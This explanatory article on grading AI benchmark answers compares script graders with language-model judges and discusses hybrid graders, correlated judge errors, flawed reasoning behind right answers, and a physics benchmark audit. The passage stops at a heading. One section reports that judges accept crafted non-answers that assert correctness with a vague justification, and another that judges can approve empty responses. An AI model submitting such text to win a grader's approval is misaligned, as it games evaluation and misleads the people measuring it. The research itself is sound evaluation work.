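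The abstract of *TinyV* describes the result as over 38% of model responses, but the figure is a share of rejections. It is compatible with a much lower error rate among correct answers. If a share A of all responses is correct, the grader has recall R, and it accepts no wrong answers, then the share of its rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{A(1-R)}{A(1-R) + (1-A)}$$

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (a recall of 0.9) and rejects every wrong one, some of the answers it marks wrong will actually be correct. That share is 9% for a model that is right half the time, 38% for one that is right 86% of the time, and 76% for one that is right 97% of the time. It rises because better models make fewer mistakes, while the grader still rejects a tenth of their correct answers.

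There were about a million responses, four to each of 250,000 problems, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000. Its 87,000 false rejections were therefore at least 10% of all correct answers, which is within the range that Huang and colleagues found for mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a similar figure of 10.4% for a script on competition problems.

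Scripts reject correct answers much more often on problems chosen because they are hard to mark. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three scripts on 750 responses to such problems. The scripts accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct responses, and between 96% and 100% of the responses each script accepted were correct. These figures show how much difficult formats can raise the error rate, but they don't estimate the rate on an ordinary benchmark.

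Huang and colleagues also tried language models as graders. They got the best results by running the Hugging Face script first and passing only its rejections to a model. With general-verifier, a small model trained for marking, recall on the hardest mathematics dataset rose from 0.877 to 0.976, while precision fell from 0.988 to 0.980. They then replaced the answers with text designed to fool the grader, such as a statement that the answer was correct followed by a vague justification. General-verifier accepted 28.5% of these non-answers, and the worst model accepted 77.9%.

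## Does a language model mark better than a script?

A person or a good language model can easily recognise most of the correct answers that scripts reject. Evaluators use models as graders in three main ways.

The simplest way to mark with a language model is to give a general-purpose model the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask for a one-word verdict. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, telling it to check whether the two answers were equivalent and not to solve the problem itself. Another option is a smaller model trained only to compare answers, such as general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) or CompassVerifier (3 to 32 billion). In a hybrid, such as the one Huang and colleagues tested, a script marks first and a model reviews the answers it rejects. TinyV, by Xu and colleagues, is a small model built for that second stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable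 yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to recheck a script's rejections and estimate how many correct answers the script is missing.

### The same answers under different graders

Tao and colleagues list six answers with the verdicts of three scripts and OpenAI's o3. Three of the six are enough to show the differences:

| Answer | VERL's `math_reward` | Math-Verify library | VERL's `math_verify` | o3 |
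|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runs −2 to 2 and 10 to 14, in the opposite order from the reference | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| f(n) = cn + d, where the reference is f(x) = ax + b | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| A list with only some of the solutions | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The reordered answer is correct. The renamed one is nearly correct but omits the reference's condition that the slope be positive. The incomplete list should fail, and Tao and colleagues warn that o3 may give too much credit because it is flexible. VERL's `math_verify` and o3 gave the same marks on the other three answers, so the best script marked better than the model in this small, hand-picked set. A hybrid accepts any answer that either part accepts, so with o3 as the reviewer it would pass all six, including the incomplete list.

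Whether a language model judge accepts a rounded number depends on its instructions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces a prompt for science olympiad problems that tells the judge to accept a number "within 1 decimal place rounding" of the reference, with 6.69 and 6.7 as the example. A script with a 1% tolerance band would also accept 6.7, but one with a 0.1% band would reject it. The prompt's rule is an absolute tolerance, and taken literally it would accept 0.01 for a reference answer of 0.04, since both round to 0.0. The prompt alone doesn't show whether a judge would apply the rule literally or use common sense.

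Small trained models don't always mark better than a script. On Tao and colleagues' hard-to-mark problems, general-verifier accepted 49.5% of correct answers and 6.3% of wrong ones, which was worse on both counts than the best script, VERL's `math_verify`.

### 168 disagreements

Aggarwal and colleagues compared Math-Verify with 13 model judges on problems whose answers are equations, matrices, piecewise functions and similar objects. They collected 200 responses on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, half of them accepted only by the script and half only by o3. Two people marked each response, and the 168 on which they gave the same verdict became the test. It has 75 correct answers and 93 wrong ones. Converted into counts, some of the published percentages are:

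| Grader | Right verdicts (of 168) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 | 88 | 70 |
| general-verifier | 139 | 14 | 5 |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 154 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 155 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | 158 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 2 | 6 |

(The figures for general-verifier fit together only if ten of its verdicts are missing.)

The selection of test cases explains much of the script's low score of 6%. The test includes only responses on which o3 and Math-Verify disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time and their scores must add up to 100%. It leaves out every response that both marked correctly or both marked wrongly. It therefore shows which grader to trust when they disagree, but not how accurate either is on ordinary responses.

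The 88 wrong answers that Math-Verify accepted are more surprising, because Huang and colleagues found that scripts accept very few wrong answers. Aggarwal and colleagues went looking for such cases, so the count is weak evidence of how common they are. But the usual hybrid would miss these errors, because it never sends the model an answer that the script has accepted.

GPT-OSS-120B did best, even though it and a smaller model from the same family had written all the responses. A model can apparently mark its own responses well if it has a reference answer. Qwen3-4B, a general model, slightly outscored the much larger, specialised CompassVerifier. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that general models make better judges than specially trained ones, but Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark on which the specialised models were more accurate, so the question remains open.

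Model judges are also less consistent than scripts. Aggarwal and colleagues removed 128 of their 2,286 benchmark problems because the verdicts on them varied substantially. When they used GPT-OSS-120B to compare answers in pairs, it sometimes marked answer A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C, but not A as equivalent to C.

### A false acceptance rate of 33.6%

Gupta and Joshi report much worse figures for a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The judge had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a script. In their survey, they attribute these figures to Cai and colleagues and describe the judge only as an "LLM verifier". Cai and colleagues use a lightweight model for their rechecking, so the rates may not be typical of a large model.

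These rates show what a hybrid can and can't repair. Write F for the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and R for the share of correct answers that it rejects, with s for the script and m for the model. If the two make their errors independently, the hybrid's rates are

$$F = F_s + (1-F_s)\,F_m, \qquad R = R_s R_m$$

With the MATH-500 figures, R falls to 1.7%, but F stays at 33.6%, because the script sends every wrong answer on to the judge. If the model being tested is right half the time, the script would report a score of 44.8%, the judge alone 58.7%, and the hybrid 66.0%. If the judge accepted only 2% of wrong answers, the hybrid would report about 50%. A hybrid is therefore accurate only if its judge reliably rejects wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported.

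Some judges err by rejecting correct answers. In *RIDE* (2025), GPT-5-mini marked mathematics solutions from a small model without reference answers. About 98% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected 21% of the correct ones. Error rates also depend on the test set. AceMath-7B-RM, which scores solutions without a reference, accepted between 18% and 46% of the wrong responses in Tao and colleagues' test, depending on the pass mark. In another test, cited by Gupta and Joshi, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than mistakes in real attempts.

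The two kinds of grader can differ only modestly on less selected material. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a script and a model judge with human marks on 400 responses. The script had slightly higher precision, and the model had higher recall.

### Marking university physics

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark physics answers that people had already marked. The answers to the structured questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the judges were far stronger than the models whose answers they marked. Answers could earn partial credit, whereas benchmarks usually score each answer 1 or 0.

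The judges marked answers to 771 Durham University exam questions without the official solutions, which the university keeps private. Their marks ranked the answers roughly as the question setters' marks did, with a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 would mean identical order. This agreement is close enough to be useful, but it leaves plenty of disagreement about individual answers.

Another 1,151 questions, from school exams and textbooks, have public solutions. Giving the judges the official solution reduced their errors and improved the ranking. Yeadon and colleagues also gave them a false solution, to test whether they would check the physics or defer to the reference. The judges deferred at least partly, and their marks became less accurate, though the ranking held.

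Preserving the ranking does little to help a benchmark that gives each answer 1 or 0. In the Humanity's Last Exam problem whose reference answer was wrongly −√2, a judge that defers to the reference would reject the correct answer, 2 − √2, just as a script would. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar dilemma with short factual answers, where judges given only a reference are limited by its gaps, and judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

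The three human markers agreed unanimously on only 77% of the school and textbook questions, which limits how closely any judge could match them. For physics essays, the judges' ranking was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

### Why judges accept wrong answers

Wrong solutions usually look much like right ones. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists earlier findings that judges prefer long, well-formatted answers that express no doubt, and answers from themselves or closely related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests that a model may also be biased towards its own patterns of reasoning. If a mistaken belief led to the error, it also makes the error look correct on review. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checking its own olympiad answers flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, though nearly everything it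 flagged was wrong. Gupta and Joshi also report that judges can be led to approve empty responses.

A model that solves problems well may still be poor at rejecting bad solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models as writers and judges of advanced proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best writers on the undergraduate problems, but as a judge it accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones.

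A judge is less reliable when it is weaker than the model it marks, because the stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be ones that the judge would make or miss. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong responses rejected by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it marked became stronger. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. It was therefore least reliable on hard problems and strong models, where a new benchmark most needs accurate marks.

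A reference answer helps because the judge no longer has to solve the problem, but some comparisons are still hard. For example, a judge without tools would have to multiply out fifth-degree polynomials with six-digit coefficients to compare an unfamiliar form of CritPt's error-detection formula with the reference.

### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges would remove most errors if the judges made them independently. They don't. For n judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the standard estimate of the number of independent judges they are worth is

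$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

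*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, which made nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The task was text classification, so the correlation may differ for physics answers.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges may share errors because of overly literal reading, unstated conventions or similar training, but its data could not distinguish between these causes. Unstated conventions are a plausible cause in physics. If a question doesn't say which spin operators it uses, every judge may assume the more common choice and reject a correct answer that uses another. Shared errors can be harsh as well as lenient, and the judges in that study tended to give lower marks than people did.

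### Which grader suits which answer

A script is the better choice when a correct answer can be defined by exact rules. This is possible for option letters, whole numbers, measurements with a chosen tolerance, and formulas whose symbols and conventions the question defines. In these cases, a model judge can accept wrong answers that a script would reject. If the answer template is strict, the script also rejects few correct answers, so a model judge has little to fix.

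A model judge is more useful when an answer mixes mathematics with words or has a structure the script can't parse, such as a solution with conditions attached or a family of functions with arbitrary constants. The judge should have a reference answer and be at least as capable as the models it marks. It is probably safer to show the judge only the extracted final answer, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, so that persuasive working can't influence the verdict.

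A hybrid makes sense for a benchmark with both kinds of answer, provided that the script accepts only answers it can confirm by exact comparison. The script can still run some checks on the answers it passes to the model. For example, counting the solutions in a list would have caught the incomplete answer that o3 accepted.

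## Does a right final answer show right reasoning?

A grader that never misjudged a final answer would still give full marks to some bad solutions. Suppose a car moving at speed v brakes with constant deceleration a, and the question asks how far it travels before it stops. The car takes a time v/a to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so the distance is v²/(2a). A model might instead write

$$t = \frac{v}{2a}, \qquad d = vt = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

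A model can reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning if its errors cancel. Suppose a question asks how far a car travels while braking to rest from 20 m/s at 5 m/s². The model calculates a stopping time of 2 s, half the correct 4 s, then multiplies it by the initial speed instead of the average speed, which doubles the distance and gives the correct 40 m. Because the two errors cancel exactly, narrowing the tolerance band would not expose them, but asking for the stopping time as well would.

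Errors can cancel in less obvious ways. In Newton's mechanics, the escape speed from a star of mass M equals the speed of light when ½mc² = GMm/r, which gives a radius of r = 2GM/c². General relativity gives exactly the same radius for a black hole that doesn't rotate, even though the expression ½mv² fails near the speed of light and Newton's law of gravity fails in so strong a field.

### Shortcuts that reach the right answer

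Questions that began as proofs are especially exposed to this, because a final answer is often much easier to find than to prove. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, turned olympiad-style inequalities into questions with a short answer. With f(x, y) short for √(x² + (1 − y)²), one of their examples asks for the largest constant C such that

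$$f(a,b)+f(b,c)+f(c,a) \ge C$$

for all real a, b and c. The full solution uses a theorem called Minkowski's inequality. A solver who simply assumes that a, b and c all equal some number t only has to minimise 3√(t² + (1 − t)²). The minimum is at t = 1/2 and equals 3√2/2, or about 2.121, which is the right answer. But nothing in this working rules out a smaller value when a, b and c differ. A numerical search over random values would also settle near 2.121, and a model could recognise that number as 3√2/2 without deriving anything.

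Assuming that the variables are equal often gives the right answer, but not always. If a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 3, then a²b + b²c + c²a equals 3 when they are all equal but reaches 4 at (2, 1, 0). Checking the final answer would catch the shortcut only on questions like this one, where the assumption gives a wrong answer.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of real models reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning. One problem writes the cube root of 2 as a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)), where the letters are positive whole numbers, and asks for b. The answer is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B calculated this sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but both numbers round down to 3, so its final answer was still correct.

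Another problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The same model assumed that the polynomial equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, and got 17. It then checked that its polynomial meets the condition, which proves that 17 is possible but doesn't rule out a larger value. In a third case, Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without carrying out any of them, and then gave the correct answer, 245. The problem came from a public competition, so the model may have remembered the answer.

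### What people found when they read the solutions

In that study, published in February 2025, people read solutions with right answers from several Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models. The problems came from the MATH benchmark, a harder olympiad set called Omni-MATH, and AIME, an American school competition. The readers found flawed solutions from every model, dataset and sampling method, even when a model made 256 attempts at each problem and a second model picked the best. Flaws were more common on harder problems, and the general-purpose Llama models produced them more often than the mathematical Qwen models did.

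The inflation was worse for pass@k, since every extra attempt is another chance for a flawed solution to reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, so their totals include both unexplained answers and wrong arguments.

Sheng and colleagues published a larger comparison in June 2025. Olympiad medallists wrote 200 new problems, and 29 models attempted them under instructions to give rigorous steps. One model judge checked the final answer, and four others checked for particular faults: a conclusion drawn from special cases, a logical gap, an unjustified approximation and a miscalculation. The last column shows the share of problems on which all five judges passed the solution.

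| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of the models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

Grok 3 mini had nearly twice as many right answers as o3, but o3 had more than three times as many sound solutions. On average across all the models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% relied on special cases, while only 6.8% had a miscalculation.

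The design makes the gap between right answers and right reasoning look larger than it would on most benchmarks. About half the problems ask which of two expressions is larger, with six options, and a model can often find the answer by trying a few numbers. A solution fails if any judge objects, and the judge that checked arithmetic agreed with human markers only 71% of the time. The other three step judges agreed at least 91% of the time. A limit on response length also lowered some models' scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31% on the stricter measure.

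Human markers found a smaller gap between right answers and valid proofs on ordinary competition problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They took 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally checks only final answers, and had the judges check the proofs in solutions with right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when the proof also had to be valid, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

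In the wider project, two judges who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Marking errors could therefore explain much of Gemini's small fall, but not o3's. The judges' instructions allowed minor omissions, which may be one reason these losses are much smaller than those on the inequality problems.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues, in which AI models produced almost no sound solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the olympiad. When o1's final answer was right, its whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek R1. Olympiad problems are an extreme case, because the answer is often as simple as f(x) = x and nearly all the work is in the proof.

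These models are all at least a year out of date, and the best current ones can construct complete arguments. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem with a computer-checked proof. That shows what a model can do when asked for a proof, but not how often it takes a shortcut when asked only for a number. *Stress-Testing* offers some 2026 evidence from a related task. Models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The 2025 rates should not be applied to current models, but there is no good reason to assume that the gap between right answers and right reasoning has closed.

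### A sound solution with one slip

Final-answer grading can also be too harsh. Take the two masses on a string over a frictionless pulley, with m₁ the heavier, and ask for the tension T in the string. Newton's second law for each mass gives the first two equations below, and the other two follow from them:

1. m₁g − T = m₁a
2. T − m₂g = m₂a
3. a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)
4. T = 2m₁m₂g/(m₁ + m₂)

When a grader checks only the final answer, a model that gets the first three lines of working right but drops a 2 from the last line scores zero, the same as a model that writes nothing. Two physics benchmarks give partial credit in such cases, one for the steps and the other for the final formula.

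### PRISM-Physics: credit along a graph

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) stores each reference solution as a graph. Every important formula is a point, and an arrow runs to it from each formula it depends on. In the pulley problem, arrows run from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, and from lines 2 and 3 to line 4. The grader works in three stages.

It first extracts the formulas from the response and puts them into a standard form. Next it compares each one with every formula in the graph. To do this, it substitutes known constants, picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, and solves both equations for the chosen variable. The solutions must agree to about one part in a million in every trial that yields a solution, with at least ten such trials. Finally, the grader credits each matched formula and everything upstream of it. If M is the set of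 matched formulas and F the set of all formulas in the graph, the score is

$$S = \frac{|M \cup \text{ancestors of } M|}{|F|}$$

The model that dropped the 2 matches line 3, which brings lines 1 and 2 with it, and so scores 3/4, or 75%.

The weakness of this rule shows when a solver uses a different method, such as energy. After the heavier mass has fallen a distance x from rest, (m₁ − m₂)gx = ½(m₁ + m₂)v², and for the lighter mass (T − m₂g)x = ½m₂v². Dividing the second equation by the first gives the correct tension without using the acceleration. If the final formula is right, it matches line 4 and the solver gets 100%. But if the solver goes straight from the two energy equations to a tension that is half the correct value, nothing matches and the score is zero. The first response got 75% with the same slip and equally sound physics.

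There is a further oddity. Suppose the solver writes out the result of the division before making the slip:

$$\frac{T-m_2g}{(m_1-m_2)g} = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}$$

This equation only rearranges line 4, so the grader counts the final formula as reached and gives 100% for steps, even though the answer on the next line is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues prove that their scoring rule is the only one that satisfies certain conditions, including the assumption that whoever reaches a formula deserves credit for all its prerequisites. This is fair to a solver who skips a line of algebra, but it means the score can't be used to tell whether a right answer came from a bad derivation. The prompt they used to build the graphs explicitly requires full marks for a correct final answer.

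The sample problem printed in full has a reference solution that reaches the right final answer through wrong reasoning. The problem gives an electric field of strength Ae^(−br)/r pointing away from the origin, and asks for the charge density and the total charge Q. The solution correctly calculates the divergence of this field, which determines the charge density, but then switches to the divergence of a different field, Ae^(−br)/r², and so reports the wrong density. It still gets the correct total charge, Q = 0, because both fields fade so quickly with distance that the total charge must be zero.

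Under the published rule, a response of only "Q = 0" would get credit for all 24 steps in the graph, including the wrong density. The instruction stored with that part of the question even gives Q = 0 as the final answer.

At its highest effort setting, GPT-5 scored 29.4% on the benchmark's final answers and 54.1% on steps. On the hardest problems, it scored 22.0% and 50.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that final-answer scoring severely underestimates reasoning ability. But a right answer automatically earns full credit for the steps behind it, so step scoring can raise the marks for wrong answers while almost never lowering the marks for right ones.

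They also compared the scores with those of human experts on 70 solutions. The rank correlation was 0.35, against 0.29 for a model judge that marked each solution right or wrong. The agreement is modest and the advantage is small, and the paper doesn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

### PHYBench: distance between formulas

PHYBench ignores the steps and gives partial credit for a final formula that is nearly right. Its grader simplifies the answer and the reference with SymPy and turns each into a tree, in which every operation, symbol and number is a node. It then counts the fewest edits that would turn one tree into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node, with a discount for adding or removing a large branch in one piece. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives a relative distance r, and the score is

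$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & r \ge 0.6 \end{cases}$$

The expression for the correct tension, 2m₁m₂g/(m₁ + m₂), has ten nodes: the overall product, its factors 2, g, m₁ and m₂, the power that puts the sum in the denominator, the exponent −1, the sum itself, and the m₁ and m₂ inside it. Leaving out the 2 is one edit across ten nodes, so r is 0.1 and the score is 50, whatever method was used, because the method is not graded.

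The table compares the three ways of marking on the pulley problem.

| Response | Final answer only | PHYBench rule | PRISM-Physics steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tension, by either method | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Correct tension, no working | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Newton's laws, half the correct tension | 0 | 50 | 75% |
| Energy, half the correct tension | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| The same, with the division written out | 0 | 50 | 100% |

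PHYBench treats the two methods alike, but the size of its penalty has little to do with physics. Squaring the denominator of the tension is also a single edit and scores 50, although the result doesn't have the units of a force. The penalty for a factor of two also depends on the length of the formula. If the reference is a weight, mg, the tree has three nodes, and an answer of 2mg scores only 27. The score can't distinguish a slip in the last line from a misunderstanding in the first, since either can produce the same formula. A correct answer is sure of full credit only if SymPy reduces it to the same tree as the reference. This evidently failed when PHYBench gave no credit to P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

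### Marking the model's own derivation

A grader could avoid most of these problems by judging each step of the response on its own merits. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics, does this and also scores the final answer strictly. It divides the response into its main steps and scores each 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it has the right idea but a local slip, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. The steps don't have to follow the reference solution. The energy method with a missing factor of two would therefore get full marks for both energy equations and probably half marks for the last step.

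Marking the reasoning only works if the grader can tell a sound step from a merely plausible one, and a right answer can bias that judgement. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model judges with human markers on mathematics written by people, describes a geometry solution with the correct final area. The solution left out several steps that the mark scheme required, including the equations for the side lengths. Gemini filled in the missing algebra and gave it 14 out of 14. In another case, Gemini gave 11 marks to a proof that a human marker had given 2. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often model judges give too many marks.

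Judges do better when asked only whether a proof is valid. On 292 proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5's verdict matched the human one 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other.

### What should a mark certify?

Benchmark designers disagree about which of these faults matters more. *StudyBench* (2026), which draws on physics and astronomy olympiads, instructs its judge to pass a matching final answer "even if the reasoning was imperfect" and to fail a correct derivation that ends in a wrong number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, by contrast requires more than the correct formula when a question asks for a derivation. It accepts any valid derivation and does not penalize a mistake that the model explicitly corrects, but it does penalize an unresolved contradiction in a required argument.

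A right final answer is the strongest evidence of right reasoning when a bad method would give a different answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and marked only the final answers, usually after adding numerical values to make the result hard to guess. One problem adapts a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong number, so checking the final answer was enough to detect the faulty reasoning.

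GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts who wrote those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Luck is a very poor explanation for a model reaching an unguessable number that its examiner had missed.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the type of question. Let s be the share of a model's attempts that are sound, and q the chance that an unsound attempt reaches the right answer anyway. If sound attempts always reach it, the share of right answers with sound reasoning behind them is

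$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,q}$$

On the inequality problems, an average of 5% of solutions had the right answer and sound reasoning, and another 38% had the right answer but unsound reasoning. So only 12% of the right answers had sound reasoning, and q, the share of unsound solutions that still reach the right answer, was about 40%. If q were 1%, 84% of these weak models' right answers would have sound reasoning, and 99% would for a model whose attempts are sound half the time. A right answer can therefore be good evidence of sound reasoning if the questions are chosen to keep q low, especially when the model is strong.

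However, q can be higher than the chance of a blind guess. In the puzzle about points on a circle, a model that fits a polynomial to the small cases gets the right answer every time without a proof. A designer who wants q to be low has to consider the flawed methods a model might use, and can't think of all of them.

The case for requiring a derivation is that scientists use it for more than checking one answer. Newton's mechanics gives the correct radius for a black hole, but it predicts only half the true deflection of starlight passing the Sun. A reader could have spotted the problem from the derivation of the radius, which uses Newton's laws where they don't hold, but not from the radius alone. New research also has no stored answer to compare with, so other scientists have to judge the result largely by its derivation. Chandra and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that a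 calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the scientific process, after someone has chosen the theory and the question, and that success at such calculations does not imply success at research as a whole.

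## How far have grading errors moved reported scores?

Suppose a benchmark asks only for the right final answer. Its reported score can still differ from the share of answers that were right. Let a be a model's true accuracy, α the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and β the share of right answers that it rejects. The observed accuracy is then

$$p = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\,\alpha$$

If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers (α) and rejects 15% of correct ones (β), a model whose true accuracy is 95% scores about 81%, and one whose true accuracy is 20% scores about 18%. The stronger model loses 14 points and the weaker one 2, because the stronger model has more correct answers that the grader can reject. No model can be expected to score above 85% at these error rates, and an outsider could easily mistake that ceiling for a limit of the models.

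False acceptance raises weak models' scores most, because they give more wrong answers. False acceptance and false rejection cancel when a model's true accuracy a equals α/(α + β), where α is the false acceptance rate and β is the false rejection rate. Here that is about 6%. If α were 5%, they would cancel at 25%, and any model below that would score above its true accuracy.

Solving for a gives the true accuracy:

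$$a = \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

The result is sensitive to the error rates. An observed accuracy of 81% implies a true accuracy of 90% if β is 10%, and 95% if β is 15%. If β were 20%, the true accuracy would be 101%, which is impossible, so that estimate of β must be too high.

If α and β are the same for every model, the ranking stays the same, though the gaps between scores shrink, here to 84% of their true size. But β can differ between models, because notation affects grading and models differ in the notation they use. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time with a β of 15%, and model B is right 85% of the time with a β of 5%. With α at 1% for both, A scores 76.6% and B scores 80.9%. A's higher β may be due only to notation, such as writing dV/dt where the reference answers have d²x/dt².

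### The re-marking of six physics benchmarks

An audit of six physics benchmarks, published by Ansari and colleagues in September 2026, shows how large these effects can be. Yale University led the work with researchers from Jump Trading, a trading firm that also helped fund it. About 40 physicists, including faculty and graduate researchers, served as auditors. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and examinations, while experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt.

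For four benchmarks, the auditors looked only at failures of one model, GPT-5.6-Sol. It made one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen questions from UGPhysics and 100 from PRISM-Physics. It had up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions in HLE-Physics and the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions. The auditors reviewed the 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt.

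Physics PhD students then saw the question, the reference solution, one of the model's responses and a preliminary AI-written review. If the question or reference solution was defective, they recorded a benchmark error, regardless of the model's answer. Otherwise, they classified the case as a grader error or a model error.

The published counts do not separate wrong reference answers from ambiguous questions, but the examples include both. The reference formula for a PHYBench question about two spacecraft in a moving medium simplifies to zero for all inputs. A UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a damped spring can ever return to equilibrium sooner when it is underdamped than when it is critically damped. The reference answer is "No", but GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered yes. A particle released from rest under critical damping approaches equilibrium without ever reaching it, while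 an underdamped one passes through it. The textbook rule that critical damping is fastest applies to settling without overshoot, a condition the question doesn't mention.

The experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, including any the model might have got right. Each question had one reviewer, who was asked to outline an approach before reading the reference solution.

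| Benchmark | Cases reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 rejections | 86 (88%) | 4 (4%) | 8 (8%) |
| PHYBench | 56 rejections | 13 (23%) | 40 (71%) | 3 (5%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 rejections | 26 (35%) | 48 (65%) | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 rejections | 18 (82%) | 3 (14%) | 1 (5%) |
| All four | 250 rejections | 143 (57%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (5%) |
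| CMT-Benchmark | 50 questions | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 questions | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use scripted graders, and only four came from HLE-Physics, which uses a model judge. One of those four concerned the force between the ends of a polymer. The response gave a general formula and then its limit for small extensions, as the question required, with a minus sign to show attraction. The reference answer gave only the magnitude in that limit, and the judge rejected the response.

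The count of 12 model errors is uncertain because two reviewers disagreed on 56 cases, and in 22 of these one blamed the model while the other blamed the benchmark or the grader. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, the total would be at most 34, or 14% of the rejections. The main finding, that most of the rejections were not clear failures by the model, would still hold.

### Scores before and after

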